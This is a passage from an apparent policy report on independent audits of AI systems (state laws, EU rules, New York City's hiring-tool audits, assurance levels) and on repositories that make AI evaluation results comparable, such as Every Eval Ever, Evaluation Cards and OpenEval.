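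AB 1405 could affect researchers who do not consider themselves auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the law prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting an AI audit. This should protect customers from unqualified auditors. But people use the word "audit" loosely, so California should make clear that a university group can publish a bias test without registering.

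### Outside evaluators in the EU

The EU AI Act's voluntary code of practice commits signatories to outside evaluations of models with systemic risk, but the Act doesn't require a general yearly audit of foundation models. Koivula and Tlaie cite the code's commitment as evidence that regulators value independent assessment. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

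The exception for failed searches is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it could reward a company for not looking very hard. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The think tank interface wants the office to accredit a network of evaluators, and wants governments to help new ones start through grants and competitions. An official list would make it much harder for a company to claim that no evaluator was available.

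The chapter singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation is close to the social impacts that outside researchers usually study.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors published in January 2026, contains a detailed plan for auditing the leading AI companies. Auditors would examine a whole company, because a favorable finding about its main chatbot could mislead people if the company also sells a version with fewer safeguards. Some co-authors work for evaluators, such as METR and Transluce, that could get more work if audits became common.

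The plan has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the Swahili example.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Main evidence | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The auditor's own tests, some internal documents, the company's word | The chatbot scores about 88% |
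| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, staff interviews, repeats of some company tests | The company probably didn't pick its best result, and it sells the version it tested |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Continuous monitoring, access to all models and decisions | The score has stayed accurate through updates |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | The company isn't faking its records |

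Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible in January 2026, but according to the plan, heavy investment might make them possible during 2027.

SB 315 does not specify an audit level, so a company could buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law. A level 2 audit could also cost more than the maximum fine for a first failure to have any audit. The fine therefore gives large developers little reason to pay for a thorough audit, though they also have their reputations to consider.

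The plan covers misuse, unintended behavior, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with 300 recent reports in the AI Incident Database and found that the categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. The comparison is a reasonable check for sudden harms, but continuing conditions such as low pay and high energy use seldom appear as incidents. The plan also leaves out broad changes to the economy and people's gradual loss of skills, though Brundage and colleagues don't oppose audits of such effects.

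### Licensed verification organizations

Fathom, the main promoter of independent verification organizations, prefers a voluntary market. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets the outcomes it wants, licensed experts check whether AI systems achieve them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity".

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay into a compulsory fund, and would limit each finding to one version of a product in one use. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and screen job applicants, but only the screening may need outside verification. This approach is better for assessing social impacts than an audit of the whole company, because a model's bias can do far more damage in one product than in another.

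The body that approves verifiers would license them for particular kinds of work, so an organization that knows how to assess classroom tutors would not automatically qualify to assess cyberattack risks. It would also review a sample of each verifier's work, including some cases chosen at random. It could make a verifier repeat tests at the verifier's own expense, stop giving it new assignments or withdraw its license.

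Legal protection is the most contentious part of the voluntary design. Connecticut's pilot offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If a rejected applicant sued the maker of a hiring tool, for example, the maker might be able to use its verification as evidence that it had taken care. The federal discussion draft would make the verifiers themselves immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct.

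Kalkar and colleagues say findings should be "evidence, not verdicts", which seems the right limit. A court could then consider a favorable verification without having to accept it. If verification gave the company complete immunity, the applicant would have no remedy for bias the verifier missed, and a lenient verifier would be worth a lot of money to the company.

Voluntary verification also depends on customers asking for it. An employer worried about discrimination lawsuits might insist on a verified hiring tool, but few customers are likely to ask whether the people who labeled a chatbot's training data had adequate breaks.

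### New York City's hiring audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 48% of men and 36% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool, which makes this closer to a compulsory evaluation than to a true audit. The required test also doesn't cover age or disability.

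Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in *Null Compliance* (2024) that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment and leaves each employer to decide whether its own tool does. Without a report, an applicant can't tell whether the employer has no tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

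Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Complaints are also a poor way to find this kind of violation, because applicants often don't know that software rejected them.

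The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the city drew the law too narrowly to change employers' behavior much. A better law would cover every tool that ranks or filters applicants, and require employers that don't use one to file a short statement saying so. Inspectors could check a random sample of the statements.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates the largest online platforms and search engines, which avoids the problem of letting companies decide whether the law applies to them. Each designated company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't have done other work for the company on the audited matters in the previous 12 months, or have audited it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

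The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must also publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

These audits cover social impacts because the services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including discrimination. They will also apply to ChatGPT's search function. Large accounting and consulting firms carried out most of the first round of audits, which the audited companies published in late 2024.

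The Act's legal standard is hard to audit against because it requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks but sets no numerical limits for bias. An auditor can confirm that a company assessed discrimination, held meetings and changed its product without finding out whether the product still discriminates. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether the company had done enough. The company still chooses its auditor, so it has a reason to look for a lenient one.

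### Too few auditors and too few standards

Qualified evaluators are already scarce, and Illinois developers will need auditors from January 2028, a year before California's 2029 deadline for auditors to register. The UK science and technology department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* also lists skills among the four main problems in the British market, along with quality, access to information and innovation.

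One proposed remedy, examined in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), is to turn AI auditing into a profession. Kalkar and colleagues suggest certifying individual evaluators and retesting them periodically, sometimes by adding test cases to their ordinary work without telling them. This would take years. Brundage and colleagues propose a quicker option, in which a lead auditor hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit. A recent employee of an AI company could then do a narrow technical task without leading the work. Licensing auditors for particular kinds of work would also bring in more people to audit social impacts.

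Even good auditors need standards to audit against. SB 315 requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for third-party AI assessment as nascent. The Transparency Coalition says the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2023.

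Kalkar and colleagues would begin with criteria that auditors can already verify and add others as reliable methods appear. Auditors could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information. Under this approach, a law on social impacts could start with electricity and pay. It could then cover gaps in performance between languages, measured with the same fixed tests for every developer. Broad findings about whether a model is biased should wait until experts agree more on how to measure bias.

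### Lenient auditors

The best way to stop companies from shopping around for lenient auditors is to have someone else assign and pay the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. Illinois, however, has left companies to choose and pay their own.

Some weaker protections are compatible with the Illinois approach. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. In other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that such limits would work for frontier AI, because there are so few clients. A law could also require a developer to explain publicly why it replaced its auditor. American public companies already have to report such changes.

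### False assurance

Even an honest audit can mislead people if they think it covers more than it does. A developer might pass an audit of its catastrophic-risk framework and then advertise its chatbot as "independently audited", which a school could take to mean the chatbot treats all pupils fairly. Audits also go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, so a yearly audit may describe a model the company has already replaced several times.

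Each audit should name the version, settings and uses it covers, and lapse when any of them changes significantly. Brundage and colleagues would combine yearly reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, with automatic monitoring of the model's behavior. If a company withheld information without good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

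Another remedy is to make auditors legally liable for false assurance. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* reports a commenter's view that, if auditors face this risk, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. For example, an auditor could check whether a contractor paid at least the wage that the developer published, rather than whether the model is fair.

Broad liability could therefore discourage auditors from testing for bias, while the immunity in the federal draft would remove a penalty for carelessness. A sensible compromise would make auditors liable for ignoring records or inventing results, but not for choosing a defensible method that another expert dislikes.

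### Who should approve the auditors?

A government agency can start approving auditors quickly, as California plans to do, but it may struggle to pay for the expertise it needs. Kalkar and colleagues note that the approving body doesn't have to be part of the government. For example, ABET, an American nonprofit, accredits engineering degrees using published criteria, expert reviewers and an appeals procedure. A body outside government could also be less affected by changes of government and public-sector salary caps. Whoever approves the auditors shouldn't also sell or conduct audits.

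Brundage and colleagues favor an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would be a nonprofit with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This seems the best available model, because the body could hire specialists and still have legal authority.

Politics could influence federal approval of auditors. For example, an administration hostile to bias research could refuse to approve a standard for bias audits. If each state approved its own auditors, one government couldn't block bias audits everywhere, but companies could look for the state with the weakest requirements. Legislators could reduce both risks by listing the required audit subjects in the law, including bias, energy and labor, and by setting minimum qualifications for auditors in each subject.

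## How does a shared repository make evaluation results comparable?

LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, scored 63.7% on a well-known benchmark in one evaluation and 48.8% in another. The model and the questions were the same, but the evaluators used different harnesses. A shared repository can store every score with the conditions that produced it, in the same fields each time, so that readers know which scores they can compare. It can't make scores like these two comparable.

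### One model, two scores

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with four answer choices per question. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) reports a score of 63.4% for its model, so people were surprised when the model scored much lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that run the test and traces the difference to the software.

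The program from MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most likely letter as the model's answer. HELM, a harness from Stanford, takes whatever the model is most likely to write next. If that is "Zygote", HELM marks the answer wrong, even if the correct letter was more likely than the other three. The leaderboard's harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text. The prompts also differed in small ways, such as whether the word "Choices" came before the answers.

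| Model | Berkeley program | HELM | EleutherAI harness (January 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B scores higher than LLaMA 65B in the last column and lower in the other two. Readers can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points, because EleutherAI's method lowered LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points but raised GPT-NeoX's by about seven, from roughly the level of guessing. Contributors later changed EleutherAI's harness to match the Berkeley program, so a record needs to include the harness's version as well as its name.

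Reported scores for the same model on the same test still differ. *dQwen3.5* (September 2026), a paper on a new group of language models, compares 18 published scores for competing models with its own team's results. The median difference was about two points, but two coding scores differed by about 13. Developers' choices of prompt add to the problem. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes some developers for publishing MMLU scores based on nonstandard prompting. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, more than two dozen evaluation harnesses exist, and scores for nominally identical tests can vary by up to 20 points.

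### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

Every Eval Ever is a schema and repository that the EvalEval coalition launched in February 2026. It doesn't run any tests. It translates existing results into JSON, a text format with named fields that people and programs can both read. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, divide the schema into five blocks:

1. The source block identifies who produced the result, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard.
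2. The model block gives the model's name and how the evaluator reached it. The same model can answer differently through two companies' services.
3. The configuration block holds settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are.
4. The results block holds each score, with its scale, its direction and any estimate of uncertainty.
5. The last block is optional and covers individual questions and answers, which go in a separate file.

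The source block also has a tag for the evaluator's relationship to the developer, which can be "first_party", "third_party", or "self" if the record's contributors ran the test. A consultancy whose client can veto publication would get the same "third_party" tag as a university laboratory, although Batzner and colleagues describe a third party as independent. Adding fields for who paid and who could block publication would let readers tell the two apart.

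Suppose a university tests an invented chatbot and a classifier labels 31% of its replies as toxic. A shortened record, without identification numbers and dates, might look like this:

```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example University",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "inspect_ai", "version": "unknown" },
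  "model_info": {
    "id": "example-lab/chatbot-a",
    "inference_platform": "example-lab"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [
    {
      "evaluation_name": "Toxicity test",
      "source_data": {
        "dataset_name": "Toxicity prompts",
        "source_type": "other"
      },
      "score_details": { "score": 0.31 },
      "metric_config": {
        "lower_is_better": true,
        "min_score": 0.0,
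        "max_score": 1.0,
        "score_type": "continuous",
        "evaluation_description": "Share of replies classified as toxic"
      },
      "generation_config": {
        "generation_args": { "temperature": 0.7, "max_tokens": 200 }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The line `"lower_is_better": true` indicates that a lower score on this metric is better. Without it, a program that treats higher scores as better would rank this chatbot above a second one that scored 0.12. The mistake would also distort combined scores. If both chatbots answer 80% of factual questions correctly, a simple average of accuracy and toxicity gives the first chatbot 0.56 and the second 0.46. A program that reads the line can instead average accuracy with the share of replies that aren't toxic, which gives 0.75 and 0.84.

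The minimum and maximum matter for a similar reason. A score of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 is very different from 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 100. Even two metrics with the same name, direction and scale may not be comparable. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues give Llama 2 7B's perplexity on one dataset as 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, although the model's predictions were the same.

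The sample record has this kind of gap because it omits the version of the toxicity classifier. A contributor could put the version in the schema's free-form "additional details", but a program comparing thousands of records may not find it there. Records of toxicity tests should have separate fields for the classifier and its version.

### Converting and checking results

Every Eval Ever has converters that put results from three common harnesses, HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's, into its format, because few evaluators would retype old results. HELM spreads one run over several files, so the converter takes the model's name from one, the prompts from another and the scores from a third. EleutherAI's harness stores whether higher scores are better, so its converter reverses that value to fill in the "lower_is_better" field. Volunteers have added converters for many public leaderboards.

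Converters can introduce errors. When EleutherAI's harness provides no numerical score for an individual answer, the converter enters zero and marks the answer incorrect. This is questionable even for a factual test, and if the same default were applied to a toxicity test, a missing score would look like a perfectly harmless reply. Leaving the score blank, as the schema does with unknown settings, would be safer.

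Before a record enters the repository, a program called a validator checks that it has the required fields, that numeric fields contain numbers, and that fields with a fixed list of values use one of them. Contributors can run the same check on their own computers first. The validator can't check whether a score is correct, so if someone types 0.13 instead of 0.31, the record will probably pass.

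The schema requires few fields because a stricter one would exclude most existing results. A record must identify the source, harness, model, dataset, metric and score, but it can omit the temperature or the date of the test. This is a reasonable compromise if the gaps are visible. A researcher studying the effect of temperature can exclude records that omit it, but those records are still useful for finding out which models outsiders have tested.

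Both LLaMA scores can stay in the repository under this approach. Each has its own identifier and a named harness, so the validator doesn't treat them as duplicates. If somebody submits a third score without naming the harness, the validator accepts it with a warning. The repository doesn't mark either score as correct, which seems right, since the two harnesses tested somewhat different things.

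The separate file of individual answers helps readers see why two totals differ. Each line can hold one question, the model's reply, the expected answer and the score. It can also hold a "hash", a short code computed from the question and expected answer. If either changes, the code changes too, so a program can compare the codes to check whether two evaluators used the same text.

Batzner and colleagues reran a HELM test in which models decide whether two product listings describe the same item. The official and new runs each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but none of the hashes matched. An update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so HELM had selected different product pairs. Anyone who matched the answers by ID number would have compared replies to unrelated questions.

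### Matching names

Every Eval Ever stores results as contributors submit them, so one model can appear under several names. Evaluation Cards, a second EvalEval project, reconciles these names and presents the results to readers. It combines the records from Every Eval Ever with public information about models and with benchmark descriptions that software compiles from papers and web pages (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, *Evaluation Cards*, 2026).

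Sources may call the same model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". The software first looks for the exact name in a table of known aliases. If that fails, it tries again, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It then removes any ending that is on a short list of common ones, such as those for compressed copies of a model. If there is still no match, it keeps the original name and marks it for a person to review.

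The researchers tested the software by checking 200 names of each type by hand. It was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If those errors were independent, all three names would be right for only about 66% of combinations. The share of actual results with correct names may well be higher, because common names appear in many results and are easier to match. But the researchers developed the matching rules on the same data, so the software could do worse on new submissions.

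Combining two benchmarks by mistake can create a false disagreement between results, and mistakenly splitting one benchmark in two can hide a real disagreement. Merging compressed copies of a model can also hide differences, since compression can change a model's answers. Evaluation Cards keeps the original name with each result, which readers need to check if they want to compare a particular version.

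### From a benchmark family to one metric

"GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" sounds precise, but MATH could refer to several tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues replace that single label with a path of up to five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring method | MATH-500 |
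| Split | Part of the benchmark | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

A reader can see that the 0.994 measures accuracy on one part of one benchmark. A reader could likewise trace a bias score to the part of a benchmark that covers religion or age. Not every result needs all five levels, since many benchmarks don't belong to a composite.

The path also prevents double counting. One HELM record for GPT-4o contains five benchmark scores and their average. Evaluation Cards separates them and labels the average as a summary, so it can leave that figure out of wider averages. It can also compare GPT-4o's score of 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with scores from other sources. The metric for that score keeps its original name, "COT correct", to show that the model reasoned in writing before it answered, a difference in method that the name "accuracy" would hide.

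### The four signals

Evaluation Cards adds four signals to help people judge the results:

| Signal | How the software computes it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Checks for the temperature and maximum reply length; tests of AI agents also need the harness, plan and limits | The harness and prompt in ordinary tests |
| Completeness | Averages how fully 28 fields describe a benchmark | Whether the benchmark is any good |
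| Provenance | Shows who reported a score, whether there are other reports, and which risks the benchmark involves | Who paid the evaluator |
| Comparability | Flags scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | Chance, and small but important differences |

The reproducibility signal is a yes-or-no check. The sample toxicity record passes because it lists a temperature of 0.7 and a maximum length of 200 tokens. A LLaMA record that listed both settings would also pass with its harness marked "unknown", even though the harness caused the 15-point gap. The signal should require the harness and its version for every test. Even then, a pass would show only that someone has the basic information to try rerunning the test, because the signal doesn't cover hardware or the random seed.

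In the completeness score, most fields count as one if filled in and zero if empty. A field with several parts counts in proportion, so two completed parts out of four earn half a point. A benchmark with 20 full fields, one half-full field and seven empty ones scores 20.5 out of 28, or 73%. Reuel, Chim and colleagues warn that a developer could advertise a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation.

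The provenance signal uses the relationship tag from Every Eval Ever and adds a "collaborative" category for joint work. If only the developer has reported a score, readers can see that. The software also attaches risk categories to each benchmark, but these come from automatically generated descriptions and don't affect any score.

Readers can choose between two views of the signals. The research view lists the missing settings and the differences between tests. The summary view, which is the default, gives the same information in sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Evaluation Cards gives no grades and sets no pass mark, so a hospital or regulator still has to decide whether a gap matters for its purpose.

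### Does a 5% difference mean anything?

To calculate the comparability signal, the software subtracts the lowest score from the highest and divides by the metric's range. On a scale from 0 to 100, it flags any difference of more than five points. It compares scores from different settings and scores from different reporters. LLaMA's two scores differ by 14.9 points, so they would be flagged.

But chance can produce a difference of more than five points on a small test. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and two laboratories each ask it 200 questions. The standard error of each score, which measures its typical random variation, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. The flag's threshold is therefore only about one standard error, so chance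 would still trigger the flag about 30% of the time if both laboratories did everything the same way.

More reports make false alarms more likely, because the flag compares the highest and lowest scores. With five such runs, the chance that those scores differ by more than five points is above 80%. Asking more questions reduces false alarms. If each laboratory asks 2,000, the standard error of the difference between two runs falls to 1.6 points, and two runs would trigger the flag less than 0.2% of the time.

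The problem is smaller if the laboratories use the same questions and the model answers most of them consistently. Batzner and colleagues give the probability that two runs agree on a question as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the model's probability of getting it right. That is 50% when p is 0.5, but 82% when p is 0.9. When they repeated a HELM test of factual knowledge that uses random sampling, about 92% of the individual scores agreed. With that much agreement on 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.08 / 200), or 2 points, and chance would trigger the flag only about 1% of the time.

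The same threshold can also miss real differences. If one laboratory finds that 1% of a chatbot's replies are toxic and another finds 4%, the three-point gap doesn't trigger the flag, even though the second rate is four times the first. For a service that sends a million replies a day, those rates mean 10,000 and 40,000 toxic replies.

A better signal would first test whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce, perhaps more than two standard errors, and then show its size. For rare harms it should also show the ratio. This test requires the number of questions. Every Eval Ever has a field for that number, but on average across reporting formats only 30% of results include it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold ignores random variation, and suggest different thresholds for different metrics as a possible improvement.

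The paper also uses "reporter" inconsistently. Its published formula groups results by the reporter's relationship to the developer, so it would average the scores of two outside laboratories instead of comparing them. Yet one of the paper's examples of divergence compares two outside organizations, Hugging Face and Arcadia Impact, which reported Llama 3.2 scores of 20.9% and 61.8%. Comparing organizations is more useful, because two third parties can disagree as much as a developer and its critics.

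### OpenEval starts with the question

In Every Eval Ever, individual answers are an optional attachment to a total score. OpenEval, a separate repository, makes each test question the main entry and attaches every model's replies to it. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), OpenEval contains more than 10.7 million replies from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

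OpenEval stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received. In LLaMA's case, a researcher could see that two harnesses started with the same question but only one added the word "Choices". The repository also keeps the scoring materials. A sample entry on OpenEval's website includes a reply from Gemini 3 Pro, the name of the model that graded it and the grading checklist. Another researcher could give the same reply to a different grader and see whether the score changes.

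Researchers can use replies from many models to check a benchmark's questions. They calculate a question's difficulty from the share of models that get it right. They also test whether models that do well on the rest of the benchmark tend to get that question right. If strong models get it wrong and weak ones get it right, the answer key may be wrong or the question ambiguous.

Two laboratories could get identical total scores on bAbI Task 15, which is supposed to measure simple deduction, and still learn little about models' ability to deduce. The test asks questions such as what animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When the OpenEval researchers grouped 1,000 questions by how models performed on them, the groups largely matched the correct answers. One group contained only questions with the answer "sheep", and another consisted almost entirely of questions with the answer "wolf". Models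 may have been favoring particular animals instead of reasoning.

One objection is that publishing questions lets developers train on them. The OpenEval team replies that a public record helps developers filter the questions out of their training data and helps outsiders investigate suspicious results. Such a record doesn't help against a developer that wants to cheat. The team's stronger suggestions are to keep some questions private, verify who gets access, or delay publication.

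Another objection is the extra work. Evaluators already have the replies from their test, so they don't need to pay to run it again, but they still have to convert, check and upload the files. This seems worthwhile for a benchmark that many people use to choose a model, and less so for a small exploratory test.

### Community Evals puts scores where people choose models

Hugging Face's Community Evals, which also began in February 2026, stores much less information but puts it on the pages where people download models. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), benchmarks can host their own leaderboards and automatically collect scores from those pages. The system keeps earlier versions of each submission.

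A benchmark's owner registers it by adding a file that describes how to run the test. Anyone can then propose a score for a model by submitting a short file to the model's page. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* lists only three required fields for this file: the dataset, the task and the value. A badge shows whether the score came from the model's author or the community, or has been independently verified.

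Three fields are easy to fill in but wouldn't be enough to explain the LLaMA discrepancy. The entry can include a link to its source, so EvalEval has built a converter that creates the short file from an Every Eval Ever record and links back to it. A person choosing a model sees the score first and can follow the link to find the harness and settings.

Before it submits anything, the converter looks for existing scores for the same model and task. It labels an identical score as already present and a different one as a conflict. A person must approve the submissions. The converter currently supports four benchmarks, all testing knowledge or reasoning, so it can't transfer a toxicity score. It also skips any model without a page on Hugging Face, which excludes many closed models.

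The model's author can reject a proposed score or hide it on the model's page. This lets authors remove spam and mistakes, but also hide accurate results that make their models look bad. If the evaluator also submits the full record to Every Eval Ever, the author can't hide that copy.

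## Can social-impact evaluations be compared in one repository?

Readers can directly compare two social-impact results in a repository only if the evaluators measured the same thing in the same way. This is realistic for two models' scores on one toxicity test, or for electricity figures that cover the same equipment. It is much harder for bias, because two published tests can rank the same models differently. A study of data labelers' working conditions may not produce a score at all.

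### What is missing from 102,000 results

The best evidence on how well evaluators document their results comes from Evaluation Cards. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

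Developers documented their own results less thoroughly than outsiders did. The collection had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. In those pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

A few large sources probably account for much of the 96.5%. The underlying repository, Every Eval Ever, draws on 31 reporting formats. When Batzner and colleagues weight each format equally, 23% of entries include the temperature. Some settings may also have been lost in copying, since a leaderboard can omit details that appear in the original paper.

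The project's website now covers 134,652 combinations, 78% of which omit at least one setting, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*. The site seems to check a different list of settings from the paper, so this figure doesn't prove that reporting has improved. For example, in *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the coalition asks developers to disclose the harness and its version, which the paper's check didn't require for ordinary tests.

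The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, the equivalent of three full fields out of 28. This figure reflects the project's software as much as the benchmarks. Many of the fields come from descriptions that the software compiles, and it had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. A benchmark with an excellent paper could therefore score 11% because it has no compiled description yet. For completeness, it seems only partly true that the gaps are "properties of the public reporting record", as Reuel, Chim and colleagues describe them.

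### How often do evaluators disagree?

Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% have results from only one party, often someone other than the model's developer. Outside parties supplied 87% of the 213 results for GPT-5. The developer is the only source for just 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for tests of AI agents.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues give two very different figures for disagreement between scores. Among the 1.8% of pairs with scores from several parties, or roughly 900 pairs, scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 7.2% of cases. But when they examined 181 groups of scores that several organizations had reported for the same model, benchmark and metric, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 groups, or 51.9%.

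The paper introduces the second figure with "equivalently", but the two figures measure different things. Two organizations can test a model on the same benchmark and publish results that can't be compared, for instance if one reports accuracy on the whole test and the other only on its law questions. The 7.2% figure probably counts such a pair as having no disagreement. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 166 models have results from at least two organizations, yet the software flagged only six for disagreement between parties.

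The 51.9% figure is the better guide for a reader who has found two scores on the same metric. It is still rough, because 181 groups is a small sample and some of the differences will be due to chance.

### How many results concern social impacts?

The published data don't show how many of the 102,000 results concern each of the seven dimensions. Evaluation Cards sorts benchmarks into 18 categories, and the closest to a social impact is "safety", which includes tests of toxicity and harm avoidance but also hacking contests. Bias, privacy, energy, cost and labor have no categories of their own. Neither do multilingual tests, which could reveal unequal performance; one such test, Include, appears under knowledge and language.

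The categories are also approximate. An AI model assigned them from the benchmarks' names alone, and people then corrected some of its mistakes. For example, the model had classified JudgeBench, which tests how well AI models grade answers, under law.

Evaluation Cards probably contains few social-impact results. Even if it held all of the roughly 2,700 third-party results in the 2025 survey of social-impact reporting, those results would make up less than 3% of its collection.

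Every Eval Ever contains some cost data, mostly on running AI agents. Batzner and colleagues use it to compare Codex and OpenClaw, two programs that let GPT-5.4 act as an agent. Both reached the same accuracy, but Codex cost less. This comparison is useful to customers but doesn't show what GPT-5.4 cost to build. Adding labels for the seven dimensions would take little work and would let funders see which subjects have no results.

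### Two bias tests that disagree

Meta's 2022 paper on its OPT language models compares OPT-175B with OpenAI's GPT-3 on two bias benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both test whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotypical text than to less stereotypical text, but the two models rank differently on them.

CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences. In each pair, one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotyped sentence. A model with no overall preference would score 50%.

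StereoSet offers three ways to complete a text: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that makes no sense. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the completion that fits the stereotype to the one that contradicts it, so 50% is again ideal. StereoSet combines this with a language score, which measures how often the model prefers a meaningful completion to the meaningless one.

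| Measure | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) | 67.2 | 69.5 | GPT-3 |
| StereoSet stereotype score (50 is ideal) | 60.8 | 59.9 | OPT-175B |
| StereoSet language score (higher is better) | 77.6 | 74.8 | GPT-3 |
| StereoSet combined score (higher is better) | 60.8 | 60.0 | GPT-3 |

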